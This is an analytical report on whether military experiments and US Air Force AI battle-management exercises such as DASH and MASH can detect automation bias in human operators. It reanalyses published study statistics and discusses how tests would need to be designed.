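### Four seconds or fifteen

Salatino and colleagues varied the deadline in a study of 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. They had 15 seconds in some blocks and 4 in others, and worked both with and without an AI. Its recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario but before they decided.

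The researchers used three kinds of scenarios. Some clearly called for an attack, because enemies were present and there was no risk to civilians or infrastructure. Others clearly called for holding fire, because there were no enemies or the likely harm outweighed the military benefit. In the third kind, which they called moral scenarios, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding fire could endanger allied troops.

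Salatino and colleagues expected the short time limit to make participants rely more on the AI. But their paper does not report how often participants followed the AI's recommendations, or how often the recommendations were wrong. It gives only the share of scenarios in which participants attacked: 95.8% when an attack was clearly right, 1.8% when it was clearly wrong and 60.3% in the moral scenarios. It reports no effect of either the AI or the time limit on these shares.

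That is weak evidence that the AI had no influence. In the moral scenarios, the effects of recommendations to attack and to hold fire could have cancelled each other out. In the clear ones, participants made so few mistakes that either the AI was seldom wrong or they seldom followed it when it was. The published statistics also imply that this analysis used only about 28 of the 36 participants. When participants didn't decide within four seconds, the program moved on to the next scenario. If those were the hardest decisions, the results would understate the harm done by the deadline.

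In a later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers again acted as drone operators deciding whether to attack, with or without an AI and under high or low time pressure. This time, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Time pressure by itself also did not significantly change their moral decisions.

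Of these military experiments, this one comes closest to an adequate test of the deadline's effect, because it combined wrong advice and an unaided condition with two levels of time pressure. Like the pathology and face-matching experiments, it found no significant increase in the acceptance of wrong advice. However, the preprint's abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, and readers need both to judge a finding of no increase. With only 36 people, as in the first experiment, a moderate increase could easily go undetected. The two papers also may not be independent evidence, because their tasks are so similar.

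Using obviously wrong advice makes errors easy to score, since nobody can say that the contrary evidence was too hard to find. But if a person can see at a glance that a recommendation is wrong, four seconds may be enough to reject it. A deadline should do the most harm when checking takes longer than the time available, as it would if an officer had to compare a track's altitude over several radar sweeps.

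The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* explains how the researchers chose the scenarios. Five officers rated 128 situations that differed in the importance of the target and the risks to civilians, infrastructure and allied troops. They judged 30 to be clear cases, half for attacking and half against, and 55 to be morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of those 55. The researchers kept 15 in which at least one of them said they would.

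This second panel chose to attack only 20% of the time. If the first experiment used the same 15 moral scenarios, which seems likely because the numbers match, its participants attacked about three times as often as the panel. The researchers picked these scenarios for their difficulty, and none has an agreed answer, so participants who attacked more often than the panel or followed the AI were not necessarily wrong. Therefore, only the 30 clear scenarios can reveal automation bias.

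### Feeling less responsible

After each decision in the first Brussels experiment, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Without the AI | 75.2 |
| With the AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |
| 15 seconds, moral scenarios only | 73.8 |
| 4 seconds, moral scenarios only | 70.3 |

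The AI and the time limit had small but statistically significant effects on how responsible participants felt. The AI lowered the average rating by six points on a 200-point scale (p = 0.002), and the short limit lowered it by about two and a half (p = 0.01). Participants still felt largely responsible in every condition.

Salatino and colleagues write that the lower ratings under the short limit support the idea that time pressure increases mental load and may lead to over-reliance on automation. But ratings of responsibility do not measure reliance. A person with four seconds to decide may feel less responsible simply because they had no time to think, with or without an AI. A lower rating could still matter if people who feel less responsible also check less, but the experiment did not measure checking.

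In the later preprint, participants again felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under time pressure. But they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI's recommendation was wrong, which might help testers distinguish the two forms of automation bias. Someone who feels unusually responsible after following a wrong recommendation may have followed it despite seeing contrary evidence. If their sense of responsibility doesn't change, they may never have checked the evidence. Testers would have to collect responsibility ratings before revealing the outcome, because participants who saw a picture of dead civilians would know the recommendation had been wrong.

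## Do realistic targeting tasks give the same result?

Experiments in which people approve strikes or fire weapons have produced mixed results. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from human officers. Australian cadets made about as many mistakes with an AI's wrong labels as with no labels. But people in an American drone simulation reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed with them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons and gave people very different chances to check the advice. None appears to have imposed a tight deadline, so they cannot show whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

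### A replica of a targeting aid

The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), is by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a real AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. The method was an "experimental survey", according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

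Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). He adds that more detailed information eliminated the gap. The paper's abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, makes the weaker claim that explanation features reduced it. Neither account gives the size of the gap or mentions a wrong recommendation that participants could have caught.

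Shereshevsky concludes that the study found "no evidence of automation bias in this context". But a preference between two sources is not a rate of following errors:

Source gap = P(approve given a human source) − P(approve given an AI source)

Suppose officers approve 70% of bad strikes when human analysts recommend them and 60% when an AI does. The source gap of 10 percentage points in favour of the humans looks like algorithm aversion. But if the same officers would approve only 15% of those strikes after reading the raw intelligence without a recommendation, the AI's advice still raises their error rate by 45 points. The officers defer too much to both sources, though slightly more to the human analysts.

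The Israeli result does count against the narrower claim that the Haifa researchers set out to test, that military personnel give an AI extra credit because it seems objective. It doesn't show that the participants' caution was a mistake, because the published accounts don't establish that the AI's advice was better than their own judgment. On duty, an officer can also ask a human analyst how they know something. The added information may have closed the gap by answering some of the same questions.

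A reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing page numbers, says that both experiments compared an AI with human analysts and that the second added three points of source data. If that is right, the evidence that explanation helps comes from comparing two separate experiments, and any other difference between them could have contributed. Randomly giving the source data to half the participants in one experiment would be a better test.

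The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. An approval rate therefore partly reflects how people feel about the war. Testers need strikes with an agreed right answer to find out whether people are reading the evidence properly.

The published accounts also describe only decisions to approve strikes. Officers who discount an AI's recommendation to attack may not discount its warning that civilians are present, and ignoring that warning could be the worse mistake. Officers may also be more careful in a survey than on duty, as another reader pointed out, because a survey has no queue of targets waiting for approval.

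### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian experiment included both wrong advice and an unaided baseline. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 54 trainee officers acted as the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, covering soldiers on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and some civilians in the area also carried weapons.

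Each cadet watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds and clicked a mouse to shoot. In half the scenes, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers counted a response as correct if the cadet shot someone who produced a weapon or spared someone who didn't. Some scenes had text labels, which could be right or wrong. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that identifies objects on a screen.

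The labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage had been too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group of 27 cadets, but the labels again had no significant effect.

| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage, 54 cadets | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage, 27 cadets | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

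The paper reports these percentages for the rifle-and-camera scenes alone, but their averages match its totals for all scenes. On that basis, the excess commission error was 2.3 percentage points in the clear footage and −5.5 in the blurred footage. The negative figure means cadets did better with wrong labels than with none, probably by chance.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

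Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues analysed each kind of scene separately, using a regression that estimates how the labels changed the log-odds of a correct decision. It measures correct labels and missing labels against the average of all three conditions. If the conditions are balanced, the difference between a wrong label and no label has a standard error about √3 times as large as the published ones. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error, so:

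Smallest effect likely to be detected ≈ 2.8 × √3 × published standard error

For the rifle-and-camera scenes in clear footage, the standard error is 0.21 and the result is about 1.02, which means a wrong label would have to multiply the odds of an error by about 2.8. The table converts this into error rates, assuming that cadets would make errors in 10% of cases without a label.

| Scenes | Published standard errors | Error rate with wrong labels that the test would probably detect |
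|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, clear | 0.21 | about 24% |
| Rifle or camera, blurred | 0.30–0.31 | about 33% |
| Gun or phone, clear | 0.34–0.39 | about 40% |
| Gun or phone, blurred | 0.40–0.43 | about 45% |

The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as that in the cell-classification study, where wrong advice raised the error rate from 4% to about a third, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20%. Combining all the scenes gives a more precise estimate. Even then, if every decision is treated as independent, the results for clear footage are compatible with anything from a fall in the error rate of about 6 percentage points to a rise of 10.

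### Shooting people with cameras

Many cadets mistook the unusually shaped camera for a weapon. These were their worst errors, and they had little to do with the labels. For clear footage of a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the model predicts that cadets decide correctly 94% of the time when the person has a rifle and 32% of the time when the person has a camera. That means they would shoot about two in three of the people with cameras.

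Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. They write that in the clear footage, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. That cannot be correct if half the scenes called for each decision, because the overall rate would then be 82.5%, not the 77.6% they report. The numbers fit if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, cadets were too willing to shoot, because they fired in about two-thirds of the scenes although only half contained an armed person.

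A correct label would have been most useful in the camera scenes. But the model estimates a single effect of labels for armed and unarmed people combined, so it cannot show whether the labels kept anyone with a camera from being shot.

The cadets had good reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong as often as they were right. The briefing warned them that labels could be wrong, and many said afterwards that they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed a mistake. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiment, that the warning may have led some cadets to disregard the labels entirely. How cadets respond to an aid that is right half the time is a poor guide to how they would treat one that is right 95% of the time. The researchers suggest a reliability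 of 80% for future tests.

The share of cadets who said a wrong label had negatively affected their decision rose from 34.2% in clear footage to 45.2% in blurred footage. The researchers infer that people relied on labels more when they could see less. But the cadets' decisions show no such pattern, and cadets could report a negative effect because a label confused or annoyed them, even if they did not follow it.

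### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred far more in a drone simulation in which they could not check the advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in the first of two experiments. Each of the 12 rounds went as follows:

1. Participants saw eight images of possible destinations for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies.
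2. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.
3. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with them at random.
4. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but never told them whether they were right. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and in 61.9% their decision to fire or withdraw went against their first identification. Their identifications were right 72.1% of the time at first, but only 53.8% of the time after the robot disagreed.

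Some reversals were improvements, because a robot that disagrees at random is sometimes right. The published figures allow an estimate of how many, if participants' first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in the others. Let a be the share of right answers that people abandoned and b the share of wrong answers that they corrected:

0.721a + 0.279b = 0.583

0.721(1 − a) + 0.279b = 0.538

This gives an a of about 53% and a b of about 72%. Participants gave up right answers slightly more than half the time, but they gave up wrong ones more often, so they still made some use of what they remembered. Few of these reversals were spontaneous, since participants changed their answer only 1.2% of the time when the robot agreed.

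It is doubtful that this was automation bias, because participants could check the robot's opinion only against their memory, as in the face-matching experiment. Their average confidence in their first answers was 55 out of 100. They also had no way to discover that the robot was guessing. Someone who is unsure of their memory could reasonably defer to a partner that seems competent.

The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often people reversed their decisions, but people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse theirs. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. The first experiment shows that people will change a simulated decision to kill on a machine's advice, but it had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show that they would resist the same advice from a colleague.

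### Advice from a familiar partner

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) compared a robot adviser with a human one. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser that helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21.

The cadets then faced an imaginary war and had to choose among five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about six million people, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million. After each cadet made an initial choice, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%).

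With groups this small, the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction, so the result does not contradict the Israeli finding that people prefer human sources. The result is also not an error rate, because the dilemma has no right answer. A cadet who decides that fewer deaths matter more than protecting civilians may have been persuaded by the argument rather than by the machine.

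### Why some people defer and others do not

All four studies asked about killing, but no lives were at stake. The studies differed more in what participants could check and what they knew about the adviser.

| Study | Evidence available | Time to decide | Source of advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence about the target, with more detail in some cases | No deadline reported | AI or human analysts | People preferred human sources, especially when collateral damage was high |
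| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | The scene itself, clear or blurred | About 20 seconds | AI labels, wrong as often as right | No significant effect |
| Holbrook and colleagues | A memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds | No deadline | Robot that disagreed at random | People reversed 58.3% of identifications after disagreement |
| Tossell and colleagues | The terms of the dilemma | No deadline reported | Robot or human partner of three months | About half changed their choice with either adviser |

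Much of the difference between the Australian and American results is probably because the Australians could watch the person on the screen, while participants in the drone simulation had to rely on memory. In the drone simulation, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had also been more confident at the start, with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

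The blurred footage made the task harder without making cadets follow the labels, which seems to contradict this explanation. But the cadets who saw blurred footage were more confident in their decisions than those who saw clear footage, and most cadets in both groups were confident even when they were wrong, as when they shot people with cameras. People probably turn to an aid when they feel uncertain, which is not always when they are most likely to be mistaken.

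Seeing the aid make mistakes is an equally plausible explanation. The Australians could see that some labels were wrong, and said that this destroyed their trust. Holbrook and colleagues' participants never learned whether the robot was right. Because the experiments differed in both visible evidence and visible errors, we cannot tell from them how much each mattered. A further experiment could separate the two effects by giving half the participants feedback on the aid's accuracy, under both clear and poor visibility.

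Another reason the Israeli result differs is that the study compared two sources of advice, while the others also measured whether advice changed a decision at all. A person can defer heavily to a machine and even more heavily to a human, so "aversion" in one study and "overtrust" in another could describe the same people.

The prospect of killing civilians also made people more cautious in two of the studies. Israeli personnel were most reluctant to rely on the AI when collateral damage would be high. In the drone simulation, people who had first identified the target as civilian were less likely to reverse that judgment than those who had first identified it as an enemy. But people can be cautious about firing without being sceptical of machines. An air-defence crew that holds fire can lose its own position, so its members may have no option that feels safe.

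### Countermeasures tested in military tasks

Explanation is the best-known remedy for misplaced trust, and the Israeli study is the largest military test of it. According to the abstract, explanation features led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations and less aversion to them. But a smaller gap between sources does not by itself show better judgment. Suppose an explanation raises approval of an AI's recommended strikes from 60% to 70%. The explanation has helped if the extra approvals all go to valid strikes, but if approval of invalid strikes rises by the same amount, it has made the AI more persuasive and caused more commission errors. Only a test that includes both valid and invalid strikes could distinguish these outcomes.

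A dissenting second opinion strongly affects decisions but does not necessarily improve them. In the study by Tossell and colleagues, after the cadets had responded to the first recommendation, their adviser recommended the opposite, which was to protect civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice the first time, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their original choice. Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisers present competing considerations together, though they did not test this. Presenting them together seems sensible, since advice given in sequence may favour whichever recommendation comes last.

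Warning people that an aid can fail takes fewer resources than either of these. The Australian cadets received such a warning and showed no detectable tendency to follow the wrong labels, but also no detectable benefit from the correct ones. Every cadet received the warning, so the experiment cannot show what effect it had.

Practice with feedback has better support, because it reduced errors among French aircrew judging proposals from drones. That test had right answers, unlike the Israeli survey and the cadets' dilemma, so it could show that the aircrew had become better at judging the proposals and not just more or less willing to accept them.

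## What have recent military exercises measured?

Recent US exercises have measured how fast AI tools produce battle plans and how many of those plans would work. The published results do not include how often crews accept a plan that would not work, which a test for automation bias needs to measure. The main example is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of simulated exercises that began in Las Vegas in April 2025. Some flight tests have come closer to measuring reliance by recording when pilots disengaged an AI flying their aircraft and how often they checked what it was doing.

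### Working without AI, then with it

Most DASH participants are air battle managers, who follow a battle on screens and direct aircraft and weapons. An event lasts about two weeks. Teams from software companies and a team of Air Force coders write tools for one step of battle planning, and the crews try them in a simulated battle. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people do military jobs, helps run the events.

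Henley (2025), an Air Force public affairs writer, describes DASH 1 in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training. They then faced similar but not identical scenarios with new software that suggested actions for each unit or object, from attacking it to resupplying it. With the software, they made decisions in a seventh of the time on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said machine errors were "on par with human error".

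DASH 1 began with an unaided phase, which provided a baseline that many studies of AI advice lack. But crews had already practised on a similar scenario by the time they used the tools, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The later scenarios may also have been easier or harder than the first. Another unaided run at the end would have helped to separate the effects of practice from those of the software.

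Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools could start tasks without waiting for a request. A crew used to this may stop looking for problems the software has not flagged, and so make omission errors. The published results do not show which problems the software missed or whether the crews noticed them.

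### DASH 2 and the unworkable plans

DASH 2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. Developers watched battle managers do this unaided, then wrote tools to help them. The final demonstrations compared human-only and human-machine performance on speed, quantity and quality.

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the Department of War's official account, reports that the software took under ten seconds to make a recommendation and generated about 30 times as many options as crews working alone. In one hour, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. The software was about as accurate as the humans. In one case, 70% of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment was projected to raise this to more than 90%.

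Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, was more cautious. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he told The War Zone that an algorithm had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the algorithm's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

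Claude called such errors subtle rather than blatant, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that subtle errors are harder for people to catch. These errors also matter most in a test for automation bias. A battle manager who knows the weapon and has the weather report has enough evidence to reject the plan, but must think to combine the two.

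A reporter watched part of the event for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). When a new task appeared, the software gave the battle manager a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. One airman said the process had taken about ten minutes without the tools. Another participant said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. So crews noticed some errors, but nobody has published how many they noticed and missed.

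Developers often sat next to the battle managers during the 45-minute simulations to get their feedback. This is a good way to improve software, but it doesn't show well how people would use it in combat, because someone whose job is to criticise a tool beside its developer will probably look harder for faults than someone who only wants to finish the task.

The official account and Claude's can both be true. Software can match human accuracy and still produce many unworkable plans if humans also produce many, and the official account does not include the human error rate. The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement, but Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme by then, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. The two officers may have been describing different runs or measures.

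### How long is there to check an option?

If a tool produces 6,000 options in an hour, one person who tried to check them all would have 0.6 seconds for each:

3,600 seconds ÷ 6,000 options = 0.6 seconds per option

With 20 problems in the hour, the battle manager has three minutes to choose from the roughly 300 options the tool offers for each problem. Nobody could read them all in that time, but nobody has to. Reading only the top ten allows 18 seconds for each, and reading only the top three allows a minute. By Claude's figures, unaided operators took more than five minutes to write each plan. Checking a plan should be quicker than writing one, but a minute may not be enough to compare a weapon's sensor with the weather over the target.

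The crew's safety therefore depends heavily on the ranking. If 70% of the options are valid, about 90 of the 300 are not. Those 90 do little harm at the bottom of the list, where no one will read them, but could do a lot of harm at the top. The published validity figures do not separate the options that crews were likely to read from the rest, so a tool that is 70% valid overall could put a workable option first every time, or much less often.

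### DASH 3 and the 97% tool

During DASH 3 in September 2025, US, Canadian and British crews had to produce whole courses of action. For a bomber, this could mean planning several routes to the target, each with its own refuelling, intelligence and cyber support. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. The humans typically took about 19 minutes, while the AI systems took less than one.

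This comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that the company behind the 97% tool had also cleaned up all the data and adjusted the spreadsheets beforehand. The people were mostly trained in air operations but had one hour to solve problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the people often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

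The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress. Ohlund wanted them to feel they had to decide "right now", instead of sitting and waiting for a problem to solve. The stress makes DASH 3 more like combat than most laboratory experiments are. But without results from a calmer run on the same problems, it is impossible to tell how much of the humans' poor score was due to stress and how much to unfamiliar work.

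The test may also have missed the kind of error that Claude described in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff told crews about effects such as a closed airfield or a delay, a practice known as white carding. Henley does not mention cloud that would blind a sensor. If the scenarios had none, a tool could have kept ignoring cloud and still scored 97%.

Henley also reports that operators' trust in the AI rose steadily, but the evidence is participants' comments, not measurements. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially a sceptic, said her trust had increased because some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation for her own planning. Building on such outputs could be a sensible way to use an imperfect tool, but it could also be the start of the complacency that the Army saw with Patriot if crews spend less and less time looking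 for the 20% that is wrong.

### The 2026 events

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three planning steps in one event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool suggested what to do about a target, a second chose the weapons, and a third turned the choice into a course of action. Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that software built by the Air Force Research Laboratory let different companies' tools exchange data. Members of the Space Force took part for the first time, and four allied nations observed.

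Linking tools in this way could make errors more common and harder to see. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. A battle manager reading the final plan may find that its route and refuelling make sense, and not check whether the first tool picked the right action.

One participant, Captain Adam Sochia, said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. At roughly eight to twelve minutes per task, the team probably had time to check some of the software's work, although Henley does not say how they used that time. The organisers had also told participants to stress-test the AI's logic and identify its limitations. People with those instructions should catch more errors than a crew that has come to depend on the tools, so even a good result would not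 show how well crews catch errors in routine use.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way and that initial trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). He gave no error rates.

Another DASH followed in July. The U.S. Air Force's invitation to companies, *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026), gave tentative dates of 13 to 23 July. This time a Space Force officer led the crew, and the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that software scored runs with and without the companies' tools in real time so that operators and developers could see the results of each trial, but she does not give the scores.

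Real-time scoring would make automation bias much easier to measure, but showing operators the scores between trials may change how they behave. A crew that has just seen the tool improve its results has good reason to trust it more in the next run.

Ohlund wants later events to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Commanders face such problems, but testers cannot score a commission error unless they know which answer is wrong. The Brussels cadets' moral scenarios had the same limitation.

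### What the crews' own choices would show

The 97% and 48% from DASH 3 describe what the AI and the humans each produced. They do not describe the plans that crews would have approved after seeing the AI's suggestions. If crews never spoil a good plan, the quality of the final plans depends on two things:

Share of final plans that work = v + (1 − v) × c

Here v is the share of the tool's plans that work, and c is the share of its unworkable plans that the crew catches and corrects.

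| Tool's plans that work | Crew catches no errors | Crew catches half | Crew catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| 97% | 97% | 98.5% | 100% |

The quality of the final plans would give a fair idea of how well a crew was checking the 70% tool's work, but not the 97% tool's. A crew that approved every plan from the 97% tool unread would still do twice as well as the unaided crews did in DASH 3, and almost as well as a crew that checked everything.

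With a tool this reliable, an exercise may also produce no errors for the crew to catch. If 3% of the tool's plans are unworkable and a crew considers 20 of them, there is a 54% chance that all 20 are sound. Testers would need about 1,000 plans to get 30 unworkable ones. Deliberately inserting errors would solve this problem, but none of the published accounts of DASH or MASH mentions doing so.

The omission is understandable, because the Air Force set up these events to develop software and find out what to buy, which an exercise can do well without measuring automation bias. But the results do not support one DASH 2 participant's statement that human-machine teaming can improve performance "without losing operator judgment". To show that, the Air Force would have to report what operators did when the machine was wrong.

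### Pilots watching an AI fly

Tests of AI in fighter aircraft differ because the AI acts unless the pilot stops it. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used its Air Combat Evolution programme to study whether pilots would trust an AI to fly a dogfight while they dealt with the wider battle. DARPA (2023) reported that Air Force test pilots had made many flights for this purpose in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa.

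*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Iowa with nine pilots. In nine live-flight scenarios, each pilot managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded three possible signs of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They compared these with traditional trust questionnaires.

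These measures record behaviour under realistic physical conditions, which DASH lacked. But a disengagement rate has the same weakness as an agreement rate, because it does not show whether the agent was flying well or badly at the time. Highland and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet sorted the trust they measured into appropriate, excessive and insufficient trust.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment, partly funded by the same DARPA programme, on a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the autopilot and other work. During live combat manoeuvres, the pilots did combat-related tasks while an autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. The researchers tracked their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, performance and trust rose and workload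 fell.

The rise in trust was good only to the extent that the agent was reliable. The pilots had reason to be more relaxed if they also became quicker to notice the agent's mistakes. But if they did better at their other tasks because they had stopped watching the agent, the system could make omission errors more likely.

The programme's best-known flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI flew in dogfights against a human pilot. DefenseScoop counted 21 test flights, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots on board never had to activate the switch that disengages the AI. This is evidence that the AI flew safely, but it is little evidence about over-reliance, since a safety pilot's main job is to watch the AI, while a pilot in combat would have other work to do.

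Pilots can also trust an AI too little. The War Zone mentions a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who switched off an AI tool before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. We cannot tell whether this was algorithm aversion or good judgment without knowing what the tool would have done.

### What the test rules require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, in which the armed forces try out a system under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how a system's AI model interacts with the "human-machine team" and what the consequences of system errors could be. The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, and it must allow for erroneous inputs.

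An evaluator could use these requirements to build a good test for automation bias, but could also meet them by assessing a human-machine team's average speed and accuracy, as in the DASH results, without looking separately at the cases where the machine was wrong.

The manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense plans to add both when test procedures mature. The DASH 3 organisers, however, were worried enough about large language models to monitor the tools for invented or irrelevant output. The manual probably does not cover DASH anyway, because it deals with systems that the department is acquiring, and the DASH tools were prototypes.

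Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover earlier stages of testing. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says that testing human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what a system can do, is critical to avoiding costly rework. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published seven months later, says the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature", so programme managers have no settled way to test for calibrated trust.

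Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on weapons that can select and attack targets themselves. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", Senator Gallego's office reported. A week later, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

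Congress may put part of the existing policy into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That phrase sets a goal but not a way to measure it. An operator who approves a wrong recommendation in two seconds has made the decision, but may have exercised hardly any judgment. Many US allies have endorsed the Political Declaration, but its commitment on automation bias covers training people, not testing them.

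The Air Force may already have some of the data it would need to measure automation bias. The 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, and a caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes analysts studying workload data on 22 July 2026. If the software also logged what each tool recommended and what the crew then submitted, analysts could count how many unworkable recommendations crews submitted unchanged. They would also need to know how often unaided crews make the same mistakes on the same problems.

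## How would an exercise have to be designed to detect automation bias?

An exercise can detect automation bias if the staff know when the aid is wrong, the crews can find out that it is, and the crews face equally difficult decisions without the aid. In its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) lists automation bias and algorithm aversion among the things to measure in people who work with AI. It also warns that a test covers too few situations to rely on outcomes alone, so testers must learn whether a crew decided "for valid reasons".

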